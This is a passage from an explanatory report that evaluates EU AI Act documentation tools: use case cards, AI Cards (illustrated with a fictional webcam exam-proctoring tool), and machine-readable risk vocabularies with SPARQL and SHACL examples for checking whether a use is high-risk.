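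The participants all agreed that UML already covered much of what the Act required. They found that the traditional table lacked the type of product, the application area and the question about safety components, and added all three. They also added the Sustainable Development Goals, which the Act does not require, to help track beneficial uses. On the second day they settled the layout, wrote the lists of products and areas, converted the three examples and made two new cards, one for the scene narrator and one for software that detects cheating in exams.

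The group's approval of UML is not strong evidence, because four of its six members had prepared the tutorial that introduced it. The fields the group found missing are a more useful result, because its members knew the Act well and could say exactly what a software diagram lacked. Nobody in the workshop represented a company that sells AI, an organisation that deploys it or the people it affects.

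### The survey

The researchers then sent a questionnaire to 11 scientists who contribute to EU digital policy, seven of them with technical backgrounds. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated their knowledge of the AI Act at 3.27 on average and of UML at 2.36. They read and rated three completed cards, for the scene narrator, the driver monitor and the exam software.

| Question | Average | Meaning |
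|---|---|---|
| How easy are the use cases to understand? | 4.09 | Somewhat easy |
| How detailed is the table? | 3.00 | Adequate (5 would mean too detailed) |
| How important is the diagram compared with the table? | 3.45 | Between moderately important and important |
| How appropriate is the learning curve? | 3.55 | Between moderately and quite appropriate |
| Does the card relate well to the AI Act? | 4.18 | Somewhat, or slightly better |
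| Does it provide the information to assess the risk level? | 3.82 | Close to somewhat |

Five of the 11 participants thought an important field was missing. The researchers replied that most of the suggestions would fit under "open issues", but this works only if the person filling in the card thinks of them without the prompt that a separate field would give. One participant would have removed the type of product, another the Sustainable Development Goals and a third the diagram.

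The researchers kept all three. They have a good reason for keeping the type of product, because the application area alone does not determine the risk level. Their reason for keeping the development goals is weaker. They argue that the field may make providers think about sustainability, but it covers only goals to which a use contributes, so a provider has nowhere to record that an app increases inequality.

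Some participants could not tell the AI system from the use cases within it, which the researchers attributed to inexperience with UML. They added an explanation to the paper but did not change the diagram. They expect few problems for providers, whose engineers usually know UML. A hospital's recruitment department probably does not know UML, but it could fill in the table without the diagram.

The survey measured opinions about finished cards. The participants did not have to fill one in, and the researchers did not check whether a card led anyone to the correct risk level. A better test would give people unfamiliar systems to classify, half of them with a card and half with an ordinary description, and count the mistakes. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers call the card a proven tool for policymakers and providers. That is more than this evidence supports, especially as they left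 validation with providers and users for later.

### What the card leaves out

The researchers describe the card as a preliminary tool for assessing the risk level and only a small part of the documentation that a high-risk system needs. In 2024, Golpayegani and colleagues knew of no other method designed specifically for the AI Act, but they point out that the card omits technical information and risk management. A reader of the scene narrator's card would not learn how often the app mistakes a stranger for John, what pictures the provider trained it on, or what harm a mistake could do.

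For a deployer writing a FRIA, the main course is probably the most useful field. It must list each step in order, so the hospital could not simply write "recruitment of nursing staff" for point (a) of Article 27. Filling in the extensions would then lead the hospital to consider what happens when the tool cannot read a CV. But the card has no fields for how long or how often the hospital uses the tool, for human oversight, or for complaints.

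The use case card also has no place to explain why the organisation needs AI. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes starting with a summary of the use case that describes the situation before AI and explains why a solution without AI would not be enough. The idea came up in discussions with certification bodies, although the AI Act does not explicitly require this justification. A deployer could add it to a use case card in two sentences.

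### Since 2024

There is little sign that anyone has revised the card. According to GitLab's *use cases* page, the public repository that holds the template and examples was last updated on 27 June 2023, about a year before the final AI Act appeared. The card's lists follow a draft from 2022, so a deployer has to check them against the current law. For example, the products that the paper places in Annex II are now in Annex I, which the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover separately, according to GRIP's *EU AI Act update*. The final Act also lists monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests as a separate high-risk use. The card's list has no such entry, even though exam software was one of the researchers' own examples.

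Hupont and Gómez also wanted to build a shared catalogue of AI uses, beginning with the 60 facial processing applications from Hupont's earlier study. Workshop participants thought such a catalogue could help small companies with few lawyers find the risk level of their own systems. The 2024 paper includes five completed cards and still describes an online registry as future work. In a summary also titled *Use case cards*, Hupont and Baldassarri (2024) leave open how different industries would adapt the cards and how developers would fit them into their work.

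The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has invited organisations to contribute real AI use cases to help it develop templates for the Act's technical documentation, according to tcworld's *Share your AI use case*. Hupont later co-wrote AI Cards, which adds the technical information and risk management that the use case card lacks.

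## AI Cards

An AI Card summarises one use of an AI system on a single page, covering its technology, context, risks and legal compliance without revealing sensitive details. Golpayegani and colleagues designed AI Cards because the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system is long and partly confidential, and many of the people who need to understand the system are not AI experts. A later section explains a second version, which holds the information in a form that software can read.

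The researchers list providers, deployers, end-users, AI subjects, auditors and policymakers among the card's readers. In the doctoral thesis *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, Golpayegani (2025) revised the card and assumed that its creators would mainly be providers. Deployers could then use the cards to compare products before buying one, or to prepare a FRIA. This would help a university that has no right to see the technical documentation, but the AI Act does not require providers to supply a card.

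### How the researchers chose the contents

The researchers started from Annex IV. Two earlier studies by members of the team had identified 20 pieces of information in the Act's documentation rules and 50 in Annex IV, respectively, but neither fully covered risk management. Annex IV is mostly general, so the researchers also used two international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks.

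From the structure that ISO's management standards share, they worked out the main activities in managing AI risks. They then checked both standards for what an organisation should document about each activity, and sorted the results into four groups:

- the context, such as the system's intended purpose and the organisation's role
- the arrangements for managing risk, such as policies, responsibilities and resources
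- the work itself, before, during and after the system's operation
- the results, such as each risk's likelihood, severity, sources and consequences

The card draws mainly on the context and the results. The researchers deliberately left out organisational processes, details of management systems, and documentation of individual datasets and models. They also left out anything specific to one sector, so a card for a hospital has the same fields as a card for a bank. Many of the remaining items were too detailed for one page, so they condensed them with charts and other visual aids.

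The two standards are an awkward basis for a card about the AI Act. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier analysis by the Joint Research Centre found them insufficient for the Act's rules on risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty and does not relate it to harm to individuals, so a provider could list a lost contract as a risk and leave out a student wrongly accused of cheating. Golpayegani and colleagues meant the standards as a stopgap until European ones appeared. Two years later, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) noted in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the full list of European standards was still unpublished, although the deadline had passed.

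The paper's legal references use the article numbers from the Commission's 2021 proposal. Articles 9 (risk management), 11 (technical documentation) and 15 (accuracy) and Annex IV have the same numbers in the final Act. The EU database has moved from Article 60 to Article 71, and the reporting of serious incidents from Article 62 to Article 73.

### The nine sections, filled in for an exam tool

The paper's example is Proctify, a fictional tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams. One component measures head position, gaze direction and the location of points on the face. A model uses these measurements to flag suspicious behavior, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. This triggers an alarm on an instructor's screen, and the instructor decides what to do. A third person in the room also triggers an alarm. Proctify would almost certainly be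 high-risk under point 3(d) of Annex III.

The *metadata* comes before the nine sections and consists of the card's version, date, language, publisher and contact details, and a link to its machine-readable version. Golpayegani later added a link to the system's entry in the EU database. The date is useful because a university may have updated its software since the card was written.

The Proctify entries below come from the paper and from the machine-readable version in the thesis. The last column is an interpretation of who would normally know each fact.

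| Section | Main contents | Proctify | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Version, form of supply, AI techniques, provider, developer | Version 1.0.2, software, deep learning; AIEduX is provider and developer | Provider |
| 2. Intended use | Domain, purpose, capability, deployer, AI subject | A university detects prohibited behaviour in online exams | Both |
| 3. Key components | Name, version and documentation of each part | A facial analysis toolkit, SusBehavedModel and SusBehavedDataset | Provider and its suppliers |
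| 4. Data processing | Categories of personal data, whether there is a DPIA, other data | Video of students' faces, recorded with their consent | Deployer for the exam, provider for the training data |
| 5. Human involvement | Level of automation; the part end-users and AI subjects play | Partial automation; an instructor, a student and anyone else in the room | Mostly the deployer |
| 6. Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk in four areas; types of safeguard | Lower accuracy for darker skin; testing for bias | Provider for known weaknesses, deployer for local effects |
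| 7. Quality | Tests, and a chart of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Precision, recall and F-score of the alarms | Provider, until the deployer measures its own results |
| 8. Pre-determined changes | What will change, how often and with what effects | A change of model | Provider |
| 9. Regulations and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct | GDPR and Irish data protection law; ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001; a code on AI in teaching | Provider for the product, deployer for its own compliance |

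The *key components* section lists only a name, a version and a link or identifier for each part. If AIEduX keeps the datasheet for SusBehavedDataset confidential, the university learns little more than the dataset's name.

The *data processing* entry would record that students have consented, but this does not settle whether the recording is lawful. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and a student who has to accept the webcam to sit a compulsory exam can hardly refuse. Only the university knows whether it offers an exam hall as an alternative. Anyone else who walks into view of the webcam has not consented.

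This section also changed after the surveys described below. Golpayegani added the legal basis and the source of the data, both of which a DPIA or FRIA can use, but removed the separate types of data to avoid confusion. The original card had a place for non-personal data, which a FRIA needs, but the revised card does not, so deployers have to remember it themselves.

"A change of model" is too vague an entry under *pre-determined changes* to help a university plan its exams. If AIEduX installs the new model halfway through the exam period, half of the students will sit their exams under one model and half under another. The original card had space to record the possible effects of a change on performance and risk. The thesis replaces these with the purpose of the change, although the effects are usually more useful to a deployer.

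The last section is easy to overrate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing its AI, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate concerns information security, but neither shows that the alarms are correct. AIEduX also cannot promise that an exam complies with the GDPR, because compliance depends partly on who at the university can watch the recordings and when the university deletes them.

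### Five concepts for the intended use

The second section is the card's main description of the deployment, and AI Cards asks the provider to fill in everything after it with the use described there in mind. Its five fields come from earlier research by Golpayegani and others on the high-risk uses in Annex III. The changes in the last column are illustrative.

| Concept | Question | Proctify | A change that would matter |
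|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | In what area is the system used? | Education | In recruitment, the Act's rules on employment would apply instead |
| Purpose | What does the deployer want to achieve? | Detecting prohibited behaviour during a test | Marking the exam falls under a different high-risk use |
| Capability | What can the AI do that serves this purpose? | Analysing faces in a video | The Act bans most systems that infer emotions in education |
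| Deployer | Who uses the system? | A university | A student practising alone at home is probably outside Annex III |
| AI subject | To whom does the output apply? | The student and any other occupant of the room | Monitoring the instructors falls under the rules on workers |

The concepts have to be read together. For example, point 6(e) of Annex III covers profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Golpayegani breaks it down into a domain (law enforcement), three purposes (detection, investigation or prosecution), a capability (profiling), a set of deployers (police and other law enforcement authorities, those acting for them, and EU bodies that support them) and a subject (a natural person). A use falls under this point only if all five match. If a supermarket profiles its customers for itself to catch shoplifters, the deployer does not match, so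 point 6(e) does not apply, although another law may.

The five fields are more precise than a sentence such as "Proctify improves exam integrity". AIEduX can fill in the capability and the intended purpose, but each deployer should replace "university" and "student" with its own name and a description of its students.

To recognise a banned use, Golpayegani needed the five concepts plus the data, the place of use, and the consequences and impacts of using the system. The place matters because, for example, the Act restricts some police uses of face recognition only in publicly accessible spaces. The revised card therefore has a sixth field, for the place. That field would also be useful for Proctify, since a student's bedroom is more private than an exam hall and more likely to have someone in it who is not involved in the exam.

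Purpose and capability are also hard to tell apart, even for the researchers. AI Cards defines the purpose as the end goal, but its machine-readable version of the Proctify example lists "video analysis" among the purposes, although this is only a means. It gives the capability as facial recognition, while the description mentions only head position, gaze and points on the face. A reader could easily conclude that Proctify checks students' identities, which would raise separate legal questions. A deployer should ask the provider whether the software identifies faces or only analyses them.

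### Who takes part and what they can change

The fifth section of the card covers end-users and AI subjects. It starts with the level of automation, which in the ISO terminology ranges from full autonomy to full human control. Proctify counts as partly automated because an instructor decides what follows an alarm. That entry would no longer be correct if the university cancelled every exam with three alarms, because the same software would then be making the decision almost alone.

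For each kind of person, the card then records three facts:

- *Intended involvement* means that the provider or deployer planned for the person to take part, which is true of the student but not of a bystander.
- *Active involvement* means that the person interacts with the system. Students do so in an online exam, but they would be passive if a camera on the wall watched them write on paper.
- *Informed involvement* means that the person knows an AI system is in place.

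The fourth fact is how much control the person has over the system's output and its effects. Golpayegani and colleagues list six levels, adapted from an OECD framework. The university examples are illustrative.

| Level of control | What it could mean for a student |
|---|---|
| Can opt in | Proctify is off unless the student chooses an online exam |
| Can opt out | The student can ask for a human invigilator instead |
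| Can challenge the output | The student can dispute an alarm, and somebody has to look at it again |
| Can correct the output | The student can get the "third person" changed to "poster on the wall" |
| Can reverse the output afterwards | An appeal can restore a mark that the university cancelled |
| Cannot opt out | The student has to accept the monitoring to take the exam |

These levels are better treated as separate options than as a ranking, because more than one can apply to the same person. A student who cannot opt out may still be able to challenge an alarm, and a card with only one level ticked would leave out one of those facts. The levels also don't cover somebody who has no control at all. "Cannot opt out" comes closest, but it would group a student who has a good appeals procedure with a bystander who has none.

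For the student whose sister walks through the room during the exam, the section could look like this:

| Person | Intended | Active | Informed | Control over an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor (end-user) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can dismiss it |
| Student (AI subject) | Yes | Yes | Only if the university has mentioned the AI | Cannot opt out, but can challenge it |
| Sister (AI subject) | No | No | Probably not | None |

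The student's entry under "informed" needs care. In the paper's account, students have agreed to be recorded and know that they must be alone, but they may not know that software is evaluating their eye movements. The university could tick the box in good faith because it has a signed consent form, and the alarm could still surprise the student.

Once the sister has her own row, it is fairly obvious that the university has to decide how long to keep the pictures of her, whether the instructor can see them, and whether her walking in puts the student's exam at risk.

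Most of these facts come from the deployer, which writes the exam rules and runs the appeals, but the provider sets some limits. A student can hardly challenge an alarm if Proctify does not save the few seconds of video that triggered it, so the university should check whether it does before promising an appeal.

### What the risk and quality sections conceal

Proctify's provider has found four problems. The tool may be less accurate for students with darker skin, and it may raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It raises more false alarms and misses more cheating among students whose health conditions or disabilities affect their facial behaviour. Instructors may trust the alarms too much. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, these problems could harm students' mental health, careers, dignity and right to non-discrimination.

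The provider, AIEduX, can partly address this by using a more diverse dataset and testing accuracy often. The other two safeguards in the example are expert human proctors and a clear procedure for alarms. AIEduX can recommend both, but the university has to pay the proctors and follow the procedure.

The one-page card only summarizes these findings. It shows ratings of the likelihood, severity and remaining risk for health and safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment, and whether there are technical, monitoring, cybersecurity, transparency and logging measures. The details are in the machine-readable version. A university that reads only the card could therefore see a rating for fundamental rights without learning that the tool has trouble with glasses.

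A survey participant from an EU institution made the same objection, pointing out that "fundamental rights" covers many different rights and that the card does not show which ones are at risk or whether the safeguards work. In response to a similar comment, Golpayegani changed the label from "rights" to "fundamental rights", which is clearer but still does not specify which rights are at risk.

The quality section has a related weakness. It presents a system's main qualities in a radar chart, which has one axis for each quality. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam and 20 of them cheat. Proctify raises an alarm for 18 of the 20 cheaters and for 49 of the 980 honest students. It has classified 949 students correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%, which would look excellent on the chart.

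The measures in the machine-readable version are more informative. *Recall* is the share of cheating students who set off an alarm, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. The *F-score* combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.41

Nearly three out of four alarms are wrong, even though the accuracy is 94.9%. An instructor who knows only the accuracy may treat an alarm as proof, while one who knows the precision will treat it as a reason to look at the video.

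Like the passport gate's error rate, these measures can hide differences between groups. For its FRIA, the university should ask the provider for separate false alarm rates for students with and without glasses, or count the alarms in a trial exam.

### Using the card for a FRIA

A public university that deploys Proctify needs a FRIA under Article 27. The card would partly cover most of the six points but complete none of them.

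| Point of Article 27(1) | What the card offers | What the university has to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Domain and purpose | When the alarm appears, who reviews it and what can follow |
| (b) Period and frequency | No field | For example, two exam periods a year for three years, with 6,000 exams in each |
| (c) People affected | Intended and unintended AI subjects | Students without a webcam or a private room |
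| (d) Risks to those people | Ratings for four broad areas | The harm to particular groups, such as students with a facial paralysis |
| (e) Human oversight | Whether there are monitoring measures; the end-user's control | How many students each instructor watches at once |
| (f) Measures if something goes wrong | Whether subjects can challenge, correct or reverse an output | Who decides on complaints, how quickly, and who can switch Proctify off |

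The most obvious gap is that the card has no field for period and frequency. In the example above, with 12,000 exams a year and 49 false alarms in every 1,000, the university could expect almost 600 false alarms a year, but nobody could work this out from the card.

Golpayegani and colleagues also left out fields for hardware and the user interface, although Annex IV covers both. They later added a field for the hardware platform after a survey participant asked where the AI runs. For Proctify, the university should use this field to describe the students' own equipment as well as the server. A student with an old laptop and a dim lamp may set off more alarms than one with a new webcam, and poorer students are more likely to have old laptops.

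The revised card still has no field for the interface. Proctify's interface shows an analysis of the student's head position, gaze and facial points. Some instructors would find this helpful, but others might mistake a diagram full of lines for scientific evidence. The university could fill both gaps by attaching a second page with a screenshot, the number of exams and a description of the appeals procedure. It could also ask AIEduX for sections 1, 3, 7 and 8 before signing the contract, when the company has most reason to answer.

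### The surveys

Before the first survey, experts at the Joint Research Centre commented on the card in several rounds. Three worked closely on the design and nine discussed it during development. Their comments led to four revisions of the layout and were useful for checking the legal terms, but most of these experts advise on EU policy and do not deploy AI systems.

Golpayegani and colleagues then surveyed 23 master's students in data protection, law and AI at Dublin City University, where one of the researchers works. About 30% of them (roughly seven) held notable positions in public organisations, industry or NGOs. The students attended a session about the AI Act and the card, then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

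The 23 participants agreed that the one-page version would be useful for checking compliance, preparing technical and risk documentation, and writing guidelines. All of them saw at least some value in it for communication among developers and with authorities, but four saw no value in it for informing the public. Some wanted the card to include more information, such as the system's limitations, the date of the last test, how long the organisation keeps personal data, and a key to the abbreviations. The request for a key suggests that the page was somewhat harder to read than the researchers had hoped.

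To measure usability, the researchers adapted the System Usability Scale. Participants rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "unnecessarily complex". If O is the sum of the answers to the odd-numbered statements and E the sum for the even-numbered ones, the score out of 100 is:

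Score = 2.5 × (20 + O − E)

The researchers report an average score of 66.30, but the average answers they published add up to O = 19.73 and E = 12.87, which gives 67.15. They do not explain the difference, which may be due to unanswered questions. It is too small to change the conclusion, since both scores are slightly below 68, the usual benchmark for an average score on this scale.

In their individual answers, the students found the card consistent and well integrated. But they leaned towards agreeing that people would need technical support to use it (3.35) and that they would have to learn a lot before they could get going (3.30). These two answers matter most because the card is meant to reach people without technical knowledge.

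In 2024, the researchers announced a second phase, an in-depth study with AI practitioners, auditors, standards experts and policymakers. The actual study was more modest. Golpayegani gave essentially the same questionnaire to 18 members of the ADAPT Centre, the research centre that hosted the doctorate, and to nine people from industry, policy and standards bodies who answered a public call. Including the students, there were 50 participants.

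Of the 50 participants, 86% rated the one-page version useful or very useful. The average usability score fell to 62.95. Golpayegani had filled in eight missing answers with the median for each question. The new average implies a score of about 60 for the 27 people who joined after the students. The thesis calls the overall result fairly good, considering that the card is a static page and the scale was designed for interactive products. That is a fair point about the scale, but it also makes the score weak evidence in either direction.

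In the written comments, one participant thought the cards might work best for comparing AI technologies, but found them "too simplistic but at the same time too busy" as a summary of a single technology. Another wanted a traffic light showing an overall result. A technology ethicist objected that the card presupposes someone can already identify all the main uses and impacts, and asked for a place to record what is still unknown. This would be a good addition for a deployer, who could write "we have not tested Proctify on students with tics" instead of leaving the reader to assume there is no problem.

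Participants in the two surveys did not have to fill in a card. Golpayegani acknowledges this and explains that the research focused on generating cards automatically from machine-readable data. For a university without such data, the most practical questions are how long a card takes to fill in and how many fields remain empty, and the surveys do not cover either.

### Whether one page is enough

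The most direct criticism comes from *TechOps* (2025), by Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, some of whom work for large companies such as Volkswagen and Zalando. The paper calls AI Cards and use case cards valuable but too coarse to capture the full complexity of a system's components or the technical work over its whole life, from design and development to deployment and monitoring after sale.

The alternative is a set of three longer templates for datasets, models and applications. The document for an application refers to the documents for its models and datasets, so each team describes its own work and nobody has to copy it. Each finished version of a document stays unchanged, so an auditor can reconstruct what the system was like on a given date. The templates were tried on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites.

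The criticism is correct if an AI Card is used as the technical documentation. A regulator investigating Proctify could not establish from one page how AIEduX labelled its training videos. But Golpayegani and colleagues meant the card to summarise the full documentation, not replace it, because that documentation is too long and too confidential to share widely. They left out component details for the same reason. A provider that completed all three TechOps templates would still need a summary it could show to a university.

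The two approaches also have more in common than the criticism suggests. Lucaj and colleagues recommend presenting their documents so that readers can start with an overview and open the details they need. The AI Card could serve as that overview. However, deployers may not have access to the details behind it, and would then be unable to check the overview.

There is some evidence that people work better with a summary. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a different card on 235 people, among them AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Participants read either the card or a full impact assessment report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

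That result supports short documents in general more than it supports AI Cards. Bogucka's team wrote their card in plain language and listed specific risks, the measures against them, and the benefits, whereas the AI Card condenses the risks into ratings. The test is still a good model for a future study of AI Cards because it measured what people could do with the document, not only whether they liked it.

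A summary can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a model card that reports invented answers in 3% of cases and stays the same after the real rate has risen to 9%. The paper says AI Cards and similar documents share this limitation, but it attributes this to their purpose, which is to inform people and not to monitor software, and does not consider it a defect. For Proctify, the university could compare the number of false alarms in each exam period with the figures behind the card, and ask for a new card if they no longer match.

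### Uptake

The five concepts are more widely used than the card. Herdel and colleagues used them in ExploreGen, and Bogucka and colleagues refer to them as a way to describe a specific use of AI under the Act. In the thesis, Golpayegani counted 25 citations, excluding self-citations, of five related papers by August 2024. The two most influential were the earlier papers on the vocabulary and on the high-risk uses.

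The vocabularies behind the card have since become part of a larger one maintained by a World Wide Web Consortium community group. There is much less evidence that the card itself has been adopted, and the best-documented example so far is the one for Proctify, a hypothetical product. Golpayegani left adoption to be assessed over time, and providers have had little reason to hurry because most of the Act's duties for systems like Proctify do not apply until December 2027.

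## Descriptions that software can read and check

A hospital might write in an impact assessment that "the HR team uses the tool to shortlist nurses". People understand this, but a program that searches the text for "nurses" cannot determine whether they operate the tool or are scored by it. Researchers have therefore proposed recording each fact as data with a fixed meaning. A hospital with a dozen AI systems could then search all its descriptions at once, check them for gaps, and print the same facts in a DPIA, a FRIA or an AI Card.

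The techniques come from the Semantic Web, a family of World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standards that let programs combine data from different sources.

### Ten statements about a CV tool

The basic format, RDF (Resource Description Framework), divides a description into statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The following example statements describe the tool that scores 400 nursing applicants.

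| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ex:CVTool` | `rdf:type` (is a) | `airo:AISystem` |
| 2 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:isAppliedWithinDomain` | `ex:Recruitment` |
| 3 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:hasPurpose` | `ex:ShortlistingNurses` |
| 4 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:hasCapability` | `vair:Profiling` |
| 5 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:isDeployedBy` | `ex:Hospital` |
| 6 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:hasAISubject` | `ex:Applicant` |
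| 7 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:producesOutput` | `ex:Score` |
| 8 | `ex:CVTool` | `airo:hasRisk` | `ex:UnrecognisedDiploma` |
| 9 | `ex:UnrecognisedDiploma` | `airo:hasConsequence` | `ex:ScoreTooLow` |
| 10 | `ex:ScoreTooLow` | `airo:hasImpact` | `ex:LostInterview` |

The prefix shows where a name comes from. The hospital makes up the names that begin with `ex:`, while `airo:` and `vair:` refer to published vocabularies. Each prefix stands for a web address, so `airo:hasRisk` means the same thing in every file that uses it. The object of one statement can be the subject of the next, as in statements 8 to 10, which lead from an unrecognised diploma to a lost interview.

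RDF fixes the form of a statement but not its meaning. One hospital might enter the recruiter as the "user", while another might enter the hospital itself. An ontology prevents this by defining the concepts and how they relate. In AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, the hospital is the "AI deployer" and the recruiter is an "AI user". An ontology can also record that a job applicant is a kind of natural person, so a search for natural persons will also find applicants.

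### One query and one rule

Suppose the hospital wants to know which of its systems could cost someone an interview, and who is subject to them. In SPARQL, the query language for RDF, the question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?system ?subject
WHERE {
  ?system airo:isDeployedBy ex:Hospital ;
          airo:hasAISubject ?subject ;
          airo:hasRisk ?risk .
  ?risk airo:hasConsequence ?consequence .
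  ?consequence airo:hasImpact ex:LostInterview .
}
```

Words with a question mark are blanks that the software tries to fill from the statements. Here it finds one match, the CV tool and its applicants. If the hospital later adds eleven more systems, the same query will search them all. But if somebody forgets statement 9, the remaining statements no longer connect and the query returns nothing. An empty result means only that nobody has described such a risk, although a busy manager could easily take it to mean that there is none.

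SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) is for checking a description against rules. This rule requires every AI system to have at least one safeguard:

```
ex:SafeguardRule a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass airo:AISystem ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path airo:hasRiskControl ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:message "Name at least one safeguard." ] .
```

The CV tool fails the check because none of the ten statements mentions a safeguard. In most Semantic Web reasoning, a missing statement could still be true, since someone else may have published it. SHACL counts a required statement as absent if it isn't in the data being checked, which is more useful for finding gaps in a form.

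The hospital can fix the error by adding that a second recruiter reads low-scoring CVs. The description will then pass the check even if that recruiter left in March and nobody has taken over. The rule only checks that the field has an entry, so someone still has to find out whether the entry is true.

### How the vocabularies fit together

AIRO provides the fields of a description, like those on a form, and VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, provides the options for filling them in. Golpayegani began AIRO in 2021 and at first kept everything in one file. As the file grew, it became hard to manage and reuse, so the options were moved to VAIR. With the options separate, most of AIRO can stay the same when the list of high-risk uses changes.

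AIRO has 56 types of concept and 61 relations between them. About half of its main concepts describe the use of a system, and the rest describe its risks as a chain:

- A *risk source* is something that can give rise to a risk, such as an incomplete list of nursing diplomas.
- The *risk* is that the tool does not recognise a diploma.
- The *consequence* is the direct result, a score that is too low.
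- The *impact* is the effect on people, here a nurse who loses an interview.

A safeguard can apply at any point in the chain. The provider could extend the list, a second recruiter could catch the low score, or the hospital could offer the nurse a fresh review. The chain helps an assessor notice if all the safeguards come after the damage.

AIRO separates consequence from impact because the ISO standards it builds on do not tie risk to harm to people. A provider therefore can't stop at a consequence such as "the tool produces inaccurate scores", and must also describe how those scores affect people.

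VAIR's 402 entries include 118 purposes, 44 risk sources and 32 capabilities, but only four consequences and five impacts. Golpayegani explains that the laws and standards behind VAIR contain little about specific risks, which also depend heavily on context. VAIR will therefore help the hospital describe what its tool is for much more than it will help identify whom the tool might hurt.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), maintained by a W3C community group, is broader. Organisations can use it to describe DPIAs, data breach reports and records of processing. Version 2, from 2024, extended it from personal data to AI and other technologies. Concepts from particular laws, such as the GDPR and the AI Act, are in separate extensions, so the shared core need not change when one law does.

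AIRO uses the DPV's terms for data processing and its legal basis, and the DPV has been adding concepts from AIRO and VAIR. Rintamäki and Pandit built their own work on the DPV because, of the privacy vocabularies they compared, only the DPV had a community that kept developing it. Pandit chairs that community, so his preference for the DPV is not surprising, but the reason is sound. The DPV is probably the best choice for a deployer starting now, since a vocabulary that depends on one doctoral project can stop changing when the project ends.

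### AI Cards as data

The machine-readable form of an AI Card is a set of such statements. Golpayegani wrote SPARQL queries that retrieve the facts for each section, so software can produce the visible page. After a new release, the provider updates the version statement and regenerates the card.

The queries can also collect facts from other sources. In one demonstration, a short script follows the link from an AI system to a model card on Hugging Face and copies the model's licence. Another query checks whether a system has logging measures that address harm to the right to non-discrimination, and returns yes or no. An auditor could run this query on a hundred systems in seconds, though a yes would not mean that anyone reads the logs.

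Besides the fictional exam tool Proctify, Golpayegani described two real systems in this form, using public reports of incidents. Uber's identity check compared drivers' faces with their accounts. After two failures in a row, drivers lost their contracts and licences, and the reported errors particularly affected ethnic minorities and vulnerable groups. VioGén, a Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a victim of gender violence will be assaulted again by the same person. These examples show that the vocabulary can represent real cases, but not that it would have revealed the problems beforehand, because journalists and researchers had already found them.

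### Testing whether a use is high-risk

*To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) breaks the high-risk uses in Annex III down into five core concepts: domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject. AI Cards later adopted the same five. A use matches a clause in Annex III if its five values fit that clause. Statements 2 to 6 in the table supply these values for the CV tool.

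In the thesis, Golpayegani wrote SHACL rules for the annex's 25 categories and tested each rule on two invented descriptions, one that should match and one that should not. The analysis covered five versions of the Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final text, and the same five concepts were enough to tell the categories apart in each one. This is reasonable evidence that those concepts will still be enough after future amendments, although only one person did the original annotation.

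Each rule requires that the system *not* match a high-risk clause, because SHACL produces a detailed report only when a description fails a check. A high-risk system therefore fails, and the report identifies the clause it matched. ADAPT Centre's free website, *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, lets users apply the rules through a form, choosing values from lists without seeing any code.

The published rule for point 6(e) of Annex III, on profiling in criminal investigations, also shows how easily code can depart from the law. In SHACL, a condition of this kind applies to every value in a field, so if the police list two purposes, "investigating crimes" and "planning patrols", the second does not match and the rule gives no warning. Descriptions with several purposes are common, and Proctify's has three. The printed rule also does not require the fields to have any content, so an empty description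 would count as high-risk. A programmer could correct both faults quickly, but tests with one matching and one non-matching example might not reveal them.

Other difficulties are legal, and better code will not remove them. Under Article 6(3), a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because the system does only one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
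- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them
- prepares for an assessment that a person will make

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Golpayegani's rules do not cover it.

If the hospital's tool only copied each applicant's diplomas and years of experience into a table, that might count as preparation. If it also sorted the table by experience and the recruiter read only the first page, the answer would be less clear. The software could apply the profiling condition correctly, but somebody has to decide whether to select "profiling" from the list, and that decision is most of the legal question. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly argues that criteria across the Act are often abstract, so providers and deployers have to evaluate the concrete risk themselves.

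A provider that relies on the exception has to document its reasoning and register the system. Golpayegani notes that mistakenly treating a high-risk system as harmless can lead to a heavy fine. The website warns users that it offers guidance, not legal advice.

### Why banned uses are harder to check

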